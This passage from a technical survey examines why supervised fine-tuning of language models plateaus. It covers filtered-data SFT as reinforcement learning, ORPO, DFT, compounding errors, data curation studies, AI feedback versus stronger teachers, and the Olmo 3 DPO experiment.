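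*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how quickly an imitator approaches this target. If the model is flexible enough to represent the demonstrators, its average quality can fall short of theirs or exceed it by at most the Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions. The bound on that distance shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times the data.

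Users can still get better-than-average answers from an imitator by changing how they sample from it. In the example, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, which corresponds to a sampling temperature of 0.5, raises average quality to 0.79. Always choosing the most likely answer raises it to 1. But this works only because the good answer is the most common one. If the mediocre answer were the most common, always choosing it would give an average quality of 0.5.

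If the imitation optimum explains a plateau, better demonstrations should help where more of the same quality do not. The Stack Exchange experiment in LIMA is consistent with this: using sixteen times as much data did not improve the model's grade, but filtering the data for quality did. The explanation also predicts that training on judgments can make a model better than its demonstrators. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers preferred summaries from models trained on human feedback to the human-written demonstrations. Part of the advantage came from summary length, which explained about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter models.

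Slow improvement in mathematics is poorly explained by the optimum of the imitation objective, which is to match the demonstrators. Nearly all the example solutions in GSM8K are correct, yet the Llama 3 model that Raghavendra and colleagues trained on 1,000 of them solved under half of the test problems. The model still performed far below its demonstrators, so something else must have limited it.

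### SFT on filtered data

Developers can also move the target by discarding poor answers before training. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes SFT a form of reinforcement learning. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the distribution that produced the answers, and let $R(y)$ be 1 if an answer passes the filter and 0 if it fails. The goal of reinforcement learning is to maximise the expected reward of the model's own answers, $J(\theta)$. Reweighting turns this into an average over the answers in the data:

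$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\rho(y)\,R(y)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

For any positive number, $\rho\ge 1+\log\rho$. Putting this into the formula gives

$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\text{constant}$$

Answers that fail the filter contribute nothing to the first term on the right, so that term is the SFT objective on the answers that pass, up to a scaling factor. Increasing this term raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The derivation assumes that the data source could have produced any answer the model might give. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) states the same condition in its version of the proof.

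The bound is exact only where $\rho=1$. If the model becomes ten times as likely as the source of its data to give some answer, $\rho$ is 10 but $1+\log\rho$ is only 3.3. The bound therefore loosens as the model moves away from that source, and a higher SFT objective guarantees less about the reward.

In the three-answer example, suppose a filter keeps each answer with a probability equal to its quality. It keeps all the good answers, half of the mediocre ones and none of the bad. A model that perfectly imitates the remaining data gives the good answer 71% of the time and the mediocre one 29%, for an average quality of 0.86. This is almost the same as the 0.87 from the preference objective, and a filter that kept only good answers would reach 1. Plain SFT can therefore also use judgments of quality, as long as someone makes them when selecting the data.

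Qin and Springenberg also show the limit of a single round of filtering. In their example, a player chooses at random between a right lever that always pays out and a left lever that pays out half the time. After filtering for success, the data contain twice as many pulls of the right lever as of the left. A model trained on these data pulls the right lever two-thirds of the time and wins 5/6 of the time. More data of the same kind would leave it at 5/6, although always pulling the right lever would win every time.

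Qin and Springenberg's remedy, importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), multiplies the loss on each example by $q(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, where $q$ is a slightly older copy of the model. If the model is already more likely to pull the right lever, examples of pulling it get more weight. If the model fits the weighted data fully in each round, its odds of pulling right rise from 2:1 to 4:1 to 8:1, and the probability approaches 1. With longer answers, a few examples can get very large weights and dominate training, so they limit the weights.

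Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned with iw-SFT on 1,000 carefully selected reasoning traces, scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME and 64.1% on GPQA, compared with 56.7% and 60.6% for standard SFT on the same data. The AIME difference amounts to three problems. The traces came from a closed Gemini model whose probabilities were unavailable, so the experiment used the starting model's probabilities in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The weights therefore differed from those in the theory, and a tighter bound may not explain the gain.

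### The missing negative signal

Filtering discards bad answers, along with any information about what they look like. SFT raises the probability of a demonstration's tokens, which lowers the total probability of all other tokens, but it does not single out the bad ones. The model also uses the same parameters for every answer, so training on one answer can make similar ones more likely, including worse ones.

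SFT can teach a style without teaching the difference between good and bad examples of it. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, a set of preference pairs from Anthropic. They tracked the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers. These rose together, and some rejected answers ended up more likely than the chosen ones. One reason is probably that both answers in a pair continue the same conversation, so learning to write dialogue makes both more likely. The experiment used only one small model.

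If the missing penalty matters, adding one should help. Hong and colleagues' method, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), adds a second term to the SFT loss on the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\,\log\sigma\!\Big(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_c)}{\text{odds}(y_r)}\Big),\qquad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

$P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $P$ is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, their odds are 1 and 0.67, and the penalty before scaling by $\lambda$ is 0.51. It would be 0.69 if the two answers were equally likely.

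Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, scored 48.4% on the first version of AlpacaEval after SFT, 50.6% after SFT followed by DPO, and 71.8% after ORPO. These results support the explanation less than they appear to, because DPO also pushes down the rejected answers, yet its gain of about two points is close to the standard error of 1.8. The baselines may also have been poor, since the SFT and DPO versions of Llama 2 in the same set-up produced outputs that Hong and colleagues could not evaluate.

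*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes an advantage of leaving out negative examples. A log-probability can fall without limit, so an objective that keeps lowering the probability of bad answers can ruin a model, and training on positive examples alone avoids this. However, the model then stays close to the source of its data, which limits how far it can improve before developers need to collect new samples.

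### Unequal tokens and reweighted losses

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* also argues that likelihood training does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) repeats this argument. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to the correct surname in a summary and 0.5 to "however" where "but" would do just as well. Each token adds 0.69 to the loss, although only the surname affects whether the summary is true.

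Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, locate a related problem by writing the SFT gradient as a reinforcement learning gradient. For one demonstration $y^*$, and with the prompt left out,

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ acts as a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for any other output. The factor $1/\pi_\theta(y)$ increases that reward when the demonstration is less likely. *GFT* (2026) derives the same result and describes SFT as a degenerate form of reinforcement learning, with a very sparse reward and high variance.

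Wu and colleagues blame the inverse-probability factor for poor generalisation. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels it by multiplying each token's loss by the model's current probability $p$ for that token and treating the multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. This is equivalent to maximising $p$ instead of $\log p$.

In the network's final layer, which computes a score for each token, SFT pushes the correct token's score up with a strength of $1-p$, and DFT with a strength of $p(1-p)$. For a token with a probability of 1%, these are 0.99 and about 0.01. For a token at 50%, they are 0.5 and 0.25. SFT therefore pushes hardest on improbable tokens, whose scores DFT barely changes. The SFT push never exceeds 1, so the factor $1/p$ does not by itself make gradients explode at this layer, although Wu and colleagues' account might suggest that it does.

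Ignoring surprising tokens should help if they are mostly noise, but hurt if they carry new information. Wu and colleagues found both effects. After DFT, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and function words such as "the". On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

DFT beat SFT by a wide margin on mathematics, but the derivation that inspired it doesn't fully explain why. Wu and colleagues' derivation applies to whole answers, yet weighting whole answers by their probability gave no gain, with an average score of 15.8% compared with 15.9% before training. Weighting individual tokens instead raised the average to 31.6%.

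*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) later compared SFT, iw-SFT and DFT on models that had already learned to follow instructions, and DFT's advantage largely disappeared. The scores below are average percentages over five or six mathematics benchmarks, so they are not directly comparable between the two studies.

| Study | Starting model | Before | SFT | iw-SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
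| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 39.6 | 37.2 |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.6 | 25.7 | 25.8 | 19.7 |
| *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.5 | 37.8 | 38.5 | 35.8 |
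| *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 26.7 | 25.7 | 26.6 | 25.9 |

The studies used different starting models and training data, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. The newer results fit the idea that DFT changes a model less than SFT does. On tests outside mathematics, SFT lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average by 1.4 points and raised the Llama model's by 1.7, while DFT changed each average by only about 0.4.

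Wu and colleagues also compared DFT with methods that use negative examples. They sampled four answers per question from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and trained DFT on the correct ones, reaching an average of 35.4%. DPO, trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers from the same model, reached 23.2%. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that also learns from incorrect answers, reached 32.0%. At least for this small model, the lack of negative examples can't have been the main obstacle to better mathematics scores.

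SFT may also provide an estimate of which tokens matter. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that SFT is equivalent to a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Developers can compute a reward for each token by comparing the SFT model's log-probabilities with a baseline. This reward comes only from the demonstrations, so it reflects what demonstrators tended to write, including their habitual mistakes.

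### Compounding errors

During SFT, the model predicts each token after a demonstrator's text, but in use it does so after text it has written itself. A small mistake can therefore lead to a situation that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are more likely.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic form of this argument. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while it is in situations the expert would have reached. Over $T$ steps, the chance that it leaves those situations is at most about $T\epsilon$. If it never recovers, it can then make a mistake at every remaining step, up to $T$ of them. The expected number of mistakes can grow as $T^2\epsilon$, compared with only $T\epsilon$ if each mistake had no effect on later steps.

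Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes. With an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, that number is 4.7, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

Their remedy, DAgger, has the imitator act, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the imitator reaches, and adds these corrections to the training data. The expected damage then grows only in proportion to $T$, provided an expert could recover from the imitator's mistakes within a few steps. On-policy distillation applies a similar idea to language models. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a related step for a model that operates graphical user interfaces. The model's SFT data include corrected actions so that it learns to recover from erroneous states.

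How far the argument applies to language models depends on its assumptions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert during training. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that with SFT's logarithmic loss, the amount of data needed does not grow with length under three assumptions: the model can represent the expert exactly, it uses the same parameters at every step (as a language model does), and the reward for a complete answer stays within a fixed range. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow as episodes became longer. The result for language generation was similar but less clear-cut.

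Errors compound again when the model cannot represent the demonstrator, as may happen when a small model imitates a much stronger one. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the best available model has a squared Hellinger distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the demonstrator, next-token training can produce a model with a squared distance of around $H\varepsilon^2$ for answers of $H$ tokens. In the worst case, every objective that sums separate losses for each token has this problem. This error could cause a real plateau because even unlimited data would not remove it.

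Sun and colleagues found that their models kept failing on long AIME problems after mastering shorter ones. This is consistent with compounding errors but only weak evidence for them, because independent errors at each step would also make long solutions fail more often. A stronger test would check whether a model's error rate rises after its own mistakes, and whether practice on those mistakes lowers it.

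## How much of the plateau comes from the data?

For open-ended chat, much of the plateau seems to come from the data. In several studies where adding more examples had almost stopped helping, SFT improved the model again once researchers supplied better answers or examples of a missing skill. This makes the later gains from preference training harder to interpret, because many recipes also bring in a stronger model when they change the method.

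### Better answers to the same instructions

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) built a dataset of about 52,000 instructions with almost no human labour. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, had GPT-3 produce new instructions, inputs and answers modelled on these, and discarded instructions that were too similar to existing ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 itself on the data. In a sample of 200 generated examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable.

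The team trained models on subsets of different sizes and rated them on 252 new instructions. Their quality rose up to about 16,000 instructions and then almost levelled off. The team then kept the instructions and inputs but had a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, rewrite the answers. GPT-3 did 10% better after training on the new answers than on the old ones. The loss function and the instructions were the same, so the quality of the answers must have contributed to the plateau.

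The imitation optimum predicts this plateau, since a model that imitates GPT-3's answers is unlikely to become much better than a well-prompted GPT-3. But OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with human feedback, so some of the benefit of the rewritten answers may have come from preference training, passed on through demonstrations.

The type of task mattered too. On Super-NaturalInstructions, a benchmark of standard language-processing tasks, performance levelled off after only a few hundred generated instructions. The fully trained model scored 39.9 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. When Wang and colleagues added 50,000 examples from the benchmark's own training tasks, the score rose to 51.6, so SFT could still improve GPT-3 after more generated data had stopped helping.

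### Curated and uncurated data

In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) generated instructions from existing answers. They trained a LLaMA model to predict the instruction from the answer, using 3,200 highly rated examples from Open Assistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. The model then wrote an instruction for each of about 502,000 passages of web text.

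To curate these examples, they fine-tuned another copy of LLaMA on the 3,200 originals and prompted it to score each new example from 1 to 5. They trained a better model on the originals and the top-scoring examples, used it to rescore the new examples, and kept about 42,000 with scores of at least 4.5. A looser cut-off of 4 kept about 195,000.

Adding more uncurated examples did not improve the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model against text-davinci-003, as judged by GPT-4, while adding more curated examples kept raising it. Answer length can't explain the difference, since the uncurated answers were slightly longer on average.

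The filter selected for style as well as quality. Its prompt reserves the top two scores for answers written from an AI assistant's perspective, and gives a 3 to a helpful answer that reads like a blog post. It also made many mistakes. In a test set where a human expert judged 20% of the examples to be good, only 52% of the second model's selections were good. Still, that increase may be enough to change what a model learns by imitating the examples.

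Li and colleagues summarised the growth with a fitted curve, where $w$ is the win rate in percent and $N$ is the number of examples:

$$w = \alpha \log N + C$$

Each doubling of the data adds $\alpha\log 2$ points, whatever the starting size. Going from 1,000 examples to 2,000 helps as much as going from 20,000 to 40,000, so each extra example adds about a twentieth as much at the larger size. The paper does not specify the base of the logarithm, so the table gives the gain per doubling for both common bases.

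| Dataset | $\alpha$ | Points per doubling (natural log) | Points per doubling (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated backtranslation | 6.95 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 5.40 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Open Assistant | 4.43 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| LIMA | 2.86 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Alpaca | 1.99 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| FLAN v2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Whatever the base, the slope for Alpaca-GPT4, whose answers came from GPT-4, is 2.7 times the slope for Alpaca, whose answers came from a weaker OpenAI model. Better answers can therefore increase the gain from additional examples, as well as raise the score at a given dataset size. Li and colleagues' win rates have standard errors of about three points, so the gain from doubling the Alpaca data would be too small to detect in one comparison.

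The slopes are rough estimates. LIMA has only 1,000 examples, so its slope is fitted to very few sizes. The runs also differed in the number of passes over the data, from about five at 3,200 examples to one at 51,200. Since repetition can help, the curves may understate the value of the larger sets. But every dataset followed the same schedule, so comparisons between datasets are more reliable than the slopes themselves.

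On the first version of AlpacaEval, better data did more than preference training on older data. Humpback, the 33-billion-parameter model trained on the original and curated examples, had a win rate of 79.8%. Open Assistant models of the same size scored 55.0% after SFT and 66.5% after reinforcement learning from human feedback. At 70 billion parameters, however, Humpback scored 87.9%, while Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback and far more annotated data, scored 92.7%. The scores were not corrected for answer length, and the curated answers were about 55% longer than the Open Assistant originals, which probably helped Humpback.

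### Copying style and copying ability

A stronger model can supply almost unlimited demonstrations, but a model trained on them may not learn everything the stronger model can do. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. Crowd workers compared their answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better. The ratings levelled off quickly as the amount of training data grew, but rose with the size of the base model.

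The models kept copying ChatGPT's style after the ratings had flattened. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time. That rose to 50% after 20 million tokens of training and 81% after 150 million. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time, so there was almost nothing left to copy on this measure. The models needed even less data to learn an authoritative tone, which GPT-4 found in 57% of answers before training and 99% after the first 20 million tokens.

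Factual accuracy did not also improve. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions before training, after training on the broad conversations, and after training on 6,000 short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT.

| Model | Before | Broad conversations | Targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

The targeted dataset was much smaller, but it closed more than 60% of the gap between the larger LLaMA model and ChatGPT. SFT could therefore improve accuracy on these questions, but the broad data contained too few relevant examples. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that broadly matching ChatGPT would require an enormous imitation dataset or a better base model.

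Some of the fall after broad training may come from the format of the answers. The benchmark counts only exact matches with a reference answer, and a model trained on conversations may put a correct answer inside a longer sentence. The paper also reports a learning rate of 0.002, 200 times the rate that Li and colleagues used. If this figure is right, such large updates could have damaged the models' knowledge.

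### AI feedback or a stronger teacher?

By early 2024, developers had fine-tuned many open models on GPT-3.5's answers and then trained them on GPT-4's preference judgments. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh et al., 2024) argues that this mismatch accounts for virtually all the gains from AI feedback. On this account, preference training helped because it brought in a stronger model, and SFT on GPT-4's answers would have worked at least as well.

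To test this, they used the same set of about 46,000 instructions in every experiment, taken from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. The base models came from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. For SFT alone, they trained each model on answers to all the prompts. For AI feedback, they trained it on answers to 10% of the prompts, then ran DPO on the other 90%. They chose this split after finding that Llama 7B improved quickly with the first tenth of the SFT data and very little with the rest.

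| SFT answers from | DPO on GPT-4's judgments | Result on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | Usually more than 10 points above the baseline |
| GPT-4 | No | As good as or better than GPT-3.5 answers with DPO |
| GPT-4 | Yes | Little or no better than GPT-4 answers alone |

Each preference pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the SFT model, which worked better than two answers from the SFT model. GPT-4 judged both the training pairs and the final test, using the same prompt. Sharma and colleagues regarded this as the most favourable set-up for AI feedback, since DPO trained directly on the evaluator's preferences. They found a similar pattern when Claude replaced GPT-4 as teacher and judge.

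Sharma and colleagues report most of their detailed numbers for Mistral 7B. DPO on GPT-4's judgments raised the win rate of a version trained on GPT-3.5's answers by 14.4 points. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT, raised it by at most 3.4 points, which left it about 20 points below SFT on GPT-4's answers. The researchers suspect that PPO would have done better with a larger computing budget.

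The base model also mattered. Llama 7B gained little from GPT-4's feedback, so the team checked whether Llama's own answers made poor training pairs. When they trained it on pairs built from Mistral 7B's answers instead, its win rate was 47.6%, compared with 45.0% on its own pairs. Mistral scored 68.5% on Llama's pairs and 71.1% on its own. Changing the pairs moved each model's score by 2.6 points, while the two models were 23.5 points apart on either set.

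Sharma and colleagues use a simulation to explain why imitating a teacher might work better than preference training. In it, the teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Preference training improves the student, but mostly by favouring the better answers among those the student already tends to give. For example, suppose a student gives a bad answer (quality 0) 60% of the time, a fair one (0.5) 39.9% of the time and an excellent one (1) 0.1% of the time. With $\beta=0.2$, the KL-regularised optimum raises average quality from 0.20 to 0.46, but the excellent answer still appears less than 3% of the time. Imitating a teacher who gives the excellent answer 60% of the time and the fair one otherwise would raise average quality to 0.80.

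This explains only some of the results. When GPT-4 was the teacher in both stages, the preference pairs included its answers, so they did not lack good ones, but DPO still added almost nothing. Perhaps GPT-4's answers were so easy to tell from the student's that the student learned little from the comparisons beyond what it had learned from SFT.

The choice of judge weakens the case for imitation. GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and graded the answers, so any bias towards its own style would favour the models that had copied it. The Claude experiments have the same problem, and none of the tests corrected for answer length. Using human raters or an unrelated model as the judge would be a better test.

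Even if the result holds, developers can act on it only when they have a stronger model to copy. OpenAI didn't have GPT-4 as a teacher when it was building GPT-4, and it used human feedback to train that model too. A capable teacher also doesn't help every student, as the Olmo 3 team found with Qwen3 32B's reasoning traces. Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to AI feedback. People may write short, hurried answers but recognise and prefer detailed ones, which would give human preferences an advantage over human demonstrations.

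Later results are mixed, but *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) points in the same direction as Sharma and colleagues' study, on a different kind of task. It trains agents to do household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based game, using corrections from a teacher that can see information hidden from the agent. In one set of tests, the starting agent succeeded 68.6% of the time. Training on the corrections raised this to 74.3% with DPO and 96.4% with SFT. KTO, a preference method that does not need pairs, reached 87.1% with settings that made it behave much like SFT. Lowering DPO's $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01, which loosens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, did not change its success rate.

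*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) provides some evidence against the idea that feedback helps because the judge is strong. It compares feedback from supervisors based on OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B, and finds nearly the same performance with each, although the largest has about 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. Feedback from a weak model also matched or surpassed human feedback. If preference training mainly passed on the judge's greater ability, feedback from the smallest supervisor should have produced much worse results. But the comparison does not include SFT on a stronger model's answers, so it challenges Sharma and colleagues' explanation more than their practical advice.

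### Coverage, selection and large sweeps

*Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* tries to measure what makes one dataset more useful than another of the same size. Its measure of coverage places every example on a two-dimensional map of meaning, divides the map into a grid of 500 by 500 squares, and counts the occupied ones. Its measure of depth for a single example is

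$$\widehat{ID}=\frac{\delta}{T}\times k$$

where $\delta$ is the fall in the loss on the answer after a model has gone through some SFT, $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $k$ is the number of skills or pieces of knowledge it requires. If the loss on a 200-token answer falls by 40 and the answer needs three skills, its depth is 0.6. Because some subjects have higher losses than others, the analysis ranks examples only against others in the same part of the map.

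The experiment fine-tuned a model on 36 sets of 20,000 examples each, with different levels of coverage and depth. Together, the two measures explained over 70% of the variation in loss on held-out data. All the sets were the same size, so the number of examples could not have caused the differences. This suggests that more examples from the same squares add little unless they are also richer. The result also fits what Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA found, that new prompts helped more than additional answers to old ones. But the experiment measured held-out loss, which did not track answer quality in InstructGPT or LIMA.

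Automatic selection from large pools often doesn't bring the benefits that curation did in backtranslation. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) uses two datasets with millions of examples to test methods that score examples without an outside model. Nearly all the methods struggled to beat random selection by a significant margin. Choosing diverse examples mattered more than choosing high-quality ones, and simply filtering by length gave stable improvements.

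*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tests selection methods on pools of up to 6 million examples, drawn from the data considered for the Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 models. Four of the seven methods got worse as the pool grew, even though they selected the same number of examples. One method, RDS+, improved with larger pools and beat every other method by at least two points on average. Choosing from more data can therefore still help, but only if the selection method works at that scale.

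The starting pool probably explains much of the contrast with backtranslation. Li and colleagues filtered raw web text paired with machine-written instructions. Most of that data was unsuitable, so even an inaccurate filter could remove a lot of bad examples. The larger pools contained data that other developers had already prepared for instruction tuning. When most examples are acceptable, a random sample is hard to improve on, and a filter that favours one kind of example may reduce coverage.

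Which data works best also depends on the model and the test. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*, trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of roughly 7 billion parameters and ten datasets. With 1,000 examples from each dataset, the curated LIMA data brought no substantial gains over Alpaca or UltraChat on a mixture of knowledge, mathematics, coding and chat benchmarks. FLAN lowered scores on most of them but raised them on Natural Questions, one of its training tasks. Whether two datasets complemented each other or conflicted could also vary by model.

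The best predictor of improvement was low perplexity under the base model, meaning that the text was already fairly predictable to the model. Topic similarity between the training data and the test was a weaker predictor. This seems to conflict with the depth measure, which favours examples that leave more to learn. Both could hold if the most useful examples are written in a familiar way but require skills the model has not yet mastered. The studies also measured different outcomes, one using benchmark scores and the other held-out loss.

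Harada and colleagues also increased the data from 1,000 to 20,000 examples for three of the base models. They then mapped the models by the probabilities each gave to a set of texts. The larger datasets moved the models only slightly on this map, and a model's position depended mainly on its family, not on its training data. Models that are close together on the map can still differ on a particular benchmark, so this is weaker evidence of a plateau than flat scores would be. But it agrees with the results for Llama and Mistral, and for the models trained to imitate ChatGPT, where changing the base model made more difference than changing the fine-tuning data.

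## What happens when preference training starts where imitation has stalled?

DPO can improve a model that further SFT on the same preferred answers makes worse. *Olmo 3* reports this for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. SFT on a stronger model's answers lowered its average score by 5.8 points, while using DPO to train it to prefer those answers to a weak model's raised the score by 2.6. A different SFT run might not have lowered the score, however.

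### One checkpoint, two training runs

The team started from a development checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think 7B that had already gone through SFT on long reasoning traces. For each prompt in a new set, they took one answer from Qwen3 32B and one from Qwen3 0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters. In one run, they continued SFT on the larger model's answers. In the other, they used DPO, with the larger model's answer as the chosen response and the smaller model's as the rejected response.

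Their version of DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, $|y|$:

$$u=\beta\Big(\frac{\ell_\theta(x,y_c)}{|y_c|}-\frac{\ell_\theta(x,y_r)}{|y_r|}\Big)$$

Without dividing by length, tiny changes in each token's log-probability could add up to a large log-ratio over a 10,000-token trace. The released Think models use $\beta=5$, so if the log-probability per token rises by 0.01 on the chosen answer and falls by 0.03 on the rejected one, $u = 5 \times (0.01 + 0.03) = 0.2$.

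| Benchmark | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | Starting model | More SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 88.8 | 55.8 | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 90.6 | 41.5 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| GPQA | 64.7 | 27.2 | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 78.2 | 29.8 | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| AGI Eval (admission tests) | 90.2 | 59.2 | 76.4 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
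| AIME 2025 | 71.0 | 15.2 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 80.3 | 11.2 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 90.9 | 14.8 | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 89.6 | 34.4 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| IFEval | 87.4 | 62.3 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average | 83.2 | 35.1 | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

SFT lowered all ten scores, most of all on LiveCodeBench and AIME 2024. DPO raised seven and lowered three. Its drop on IFEval, from 79.7 to 75.2, was slightly larger than SFT's, even though the chosen answers came from a model that scores 87.4 on that benchmark. The drops on MMLU and BigBench-Hard were small, but each was more than twice the typical variation between evaluations of the same model. That variation does not include the further variation that retraining with a different random seed would add.

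The two runs ended 8.4 points apart, but more than two-thirds of that gap arose because further SFT lowered the score. A developer could instead stop training and keep the score of 70.3. DPO's advantage over the best use of SFT in this experiment was therefore at most 2.6 points, and it would be smaller if a better-tuned SFT run had raised the score above 70.3.

### Were the chosen answers too weak?

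The team conjectures that Qwen3 32B's answers were no longer useful to imitate because they were weaker than the data the model had already seen. That earlier data, which came mainly from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, did go through stricter checks. The team ran many of the Python solutions against test cases and kept answers to precise instructions only if they passed automatic checks. The team filtered the chosen answers for DPO by topic and for mentions of other models' identities, but these filters would not remove wrong answers.

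But a weak teacher is not enough to explain this. Qwen3 32B beat the starting model on all ten benchmarks, by 12.9 points on average, so imitating its answers perfectly would have improved the model a great deal. The earlier answers may have been better still, but the starting model had not reached the level of either source. It was far from the imitation optimum, where more answers of the same quality stop helping.

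Qwen3 8B, which is only slightly larger than the student, averages 79.5 on the same ten benchmarks. This suggests that a model of roughly this size can score well above 70.3, so size alone may not explain why the student fell short of its 32-billion-parameter teacher. The comparison is loose because Qwen3 8B started from a different base model. The Olmo 3 team believes that Qwen3 8B also learned by imitation, through distillation from Qwen's largest model.

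### Mismatched traces, prompts and settings

A strong teacher's reasoning traces can still be a poor fit for a particular student. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on traces from gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, worsened a student's results on LiveCodeBench. The paper's hypothesis is that the steps in the traces differed in size and structure from the student's own reasoning.

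*Learning What to Imitate* (2026) suggests that imitation is most disruptive when the student is already confident in a different token, because the update then overwrites something it has learned. A few improbable tokens can dominate the update, because SFT pushes on each token with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the student gives that token. Suppose a 1,000-token trace contains 950 tokens to which the student gives a probability of 95%, and 50 to which it gives 1%. The first group contributes a total push of 47.5 and the second 49.5, so 5% of the tokens supply about half of the total. Many of those 50 tokens may differ from the student's preferred ones only in phrasing.

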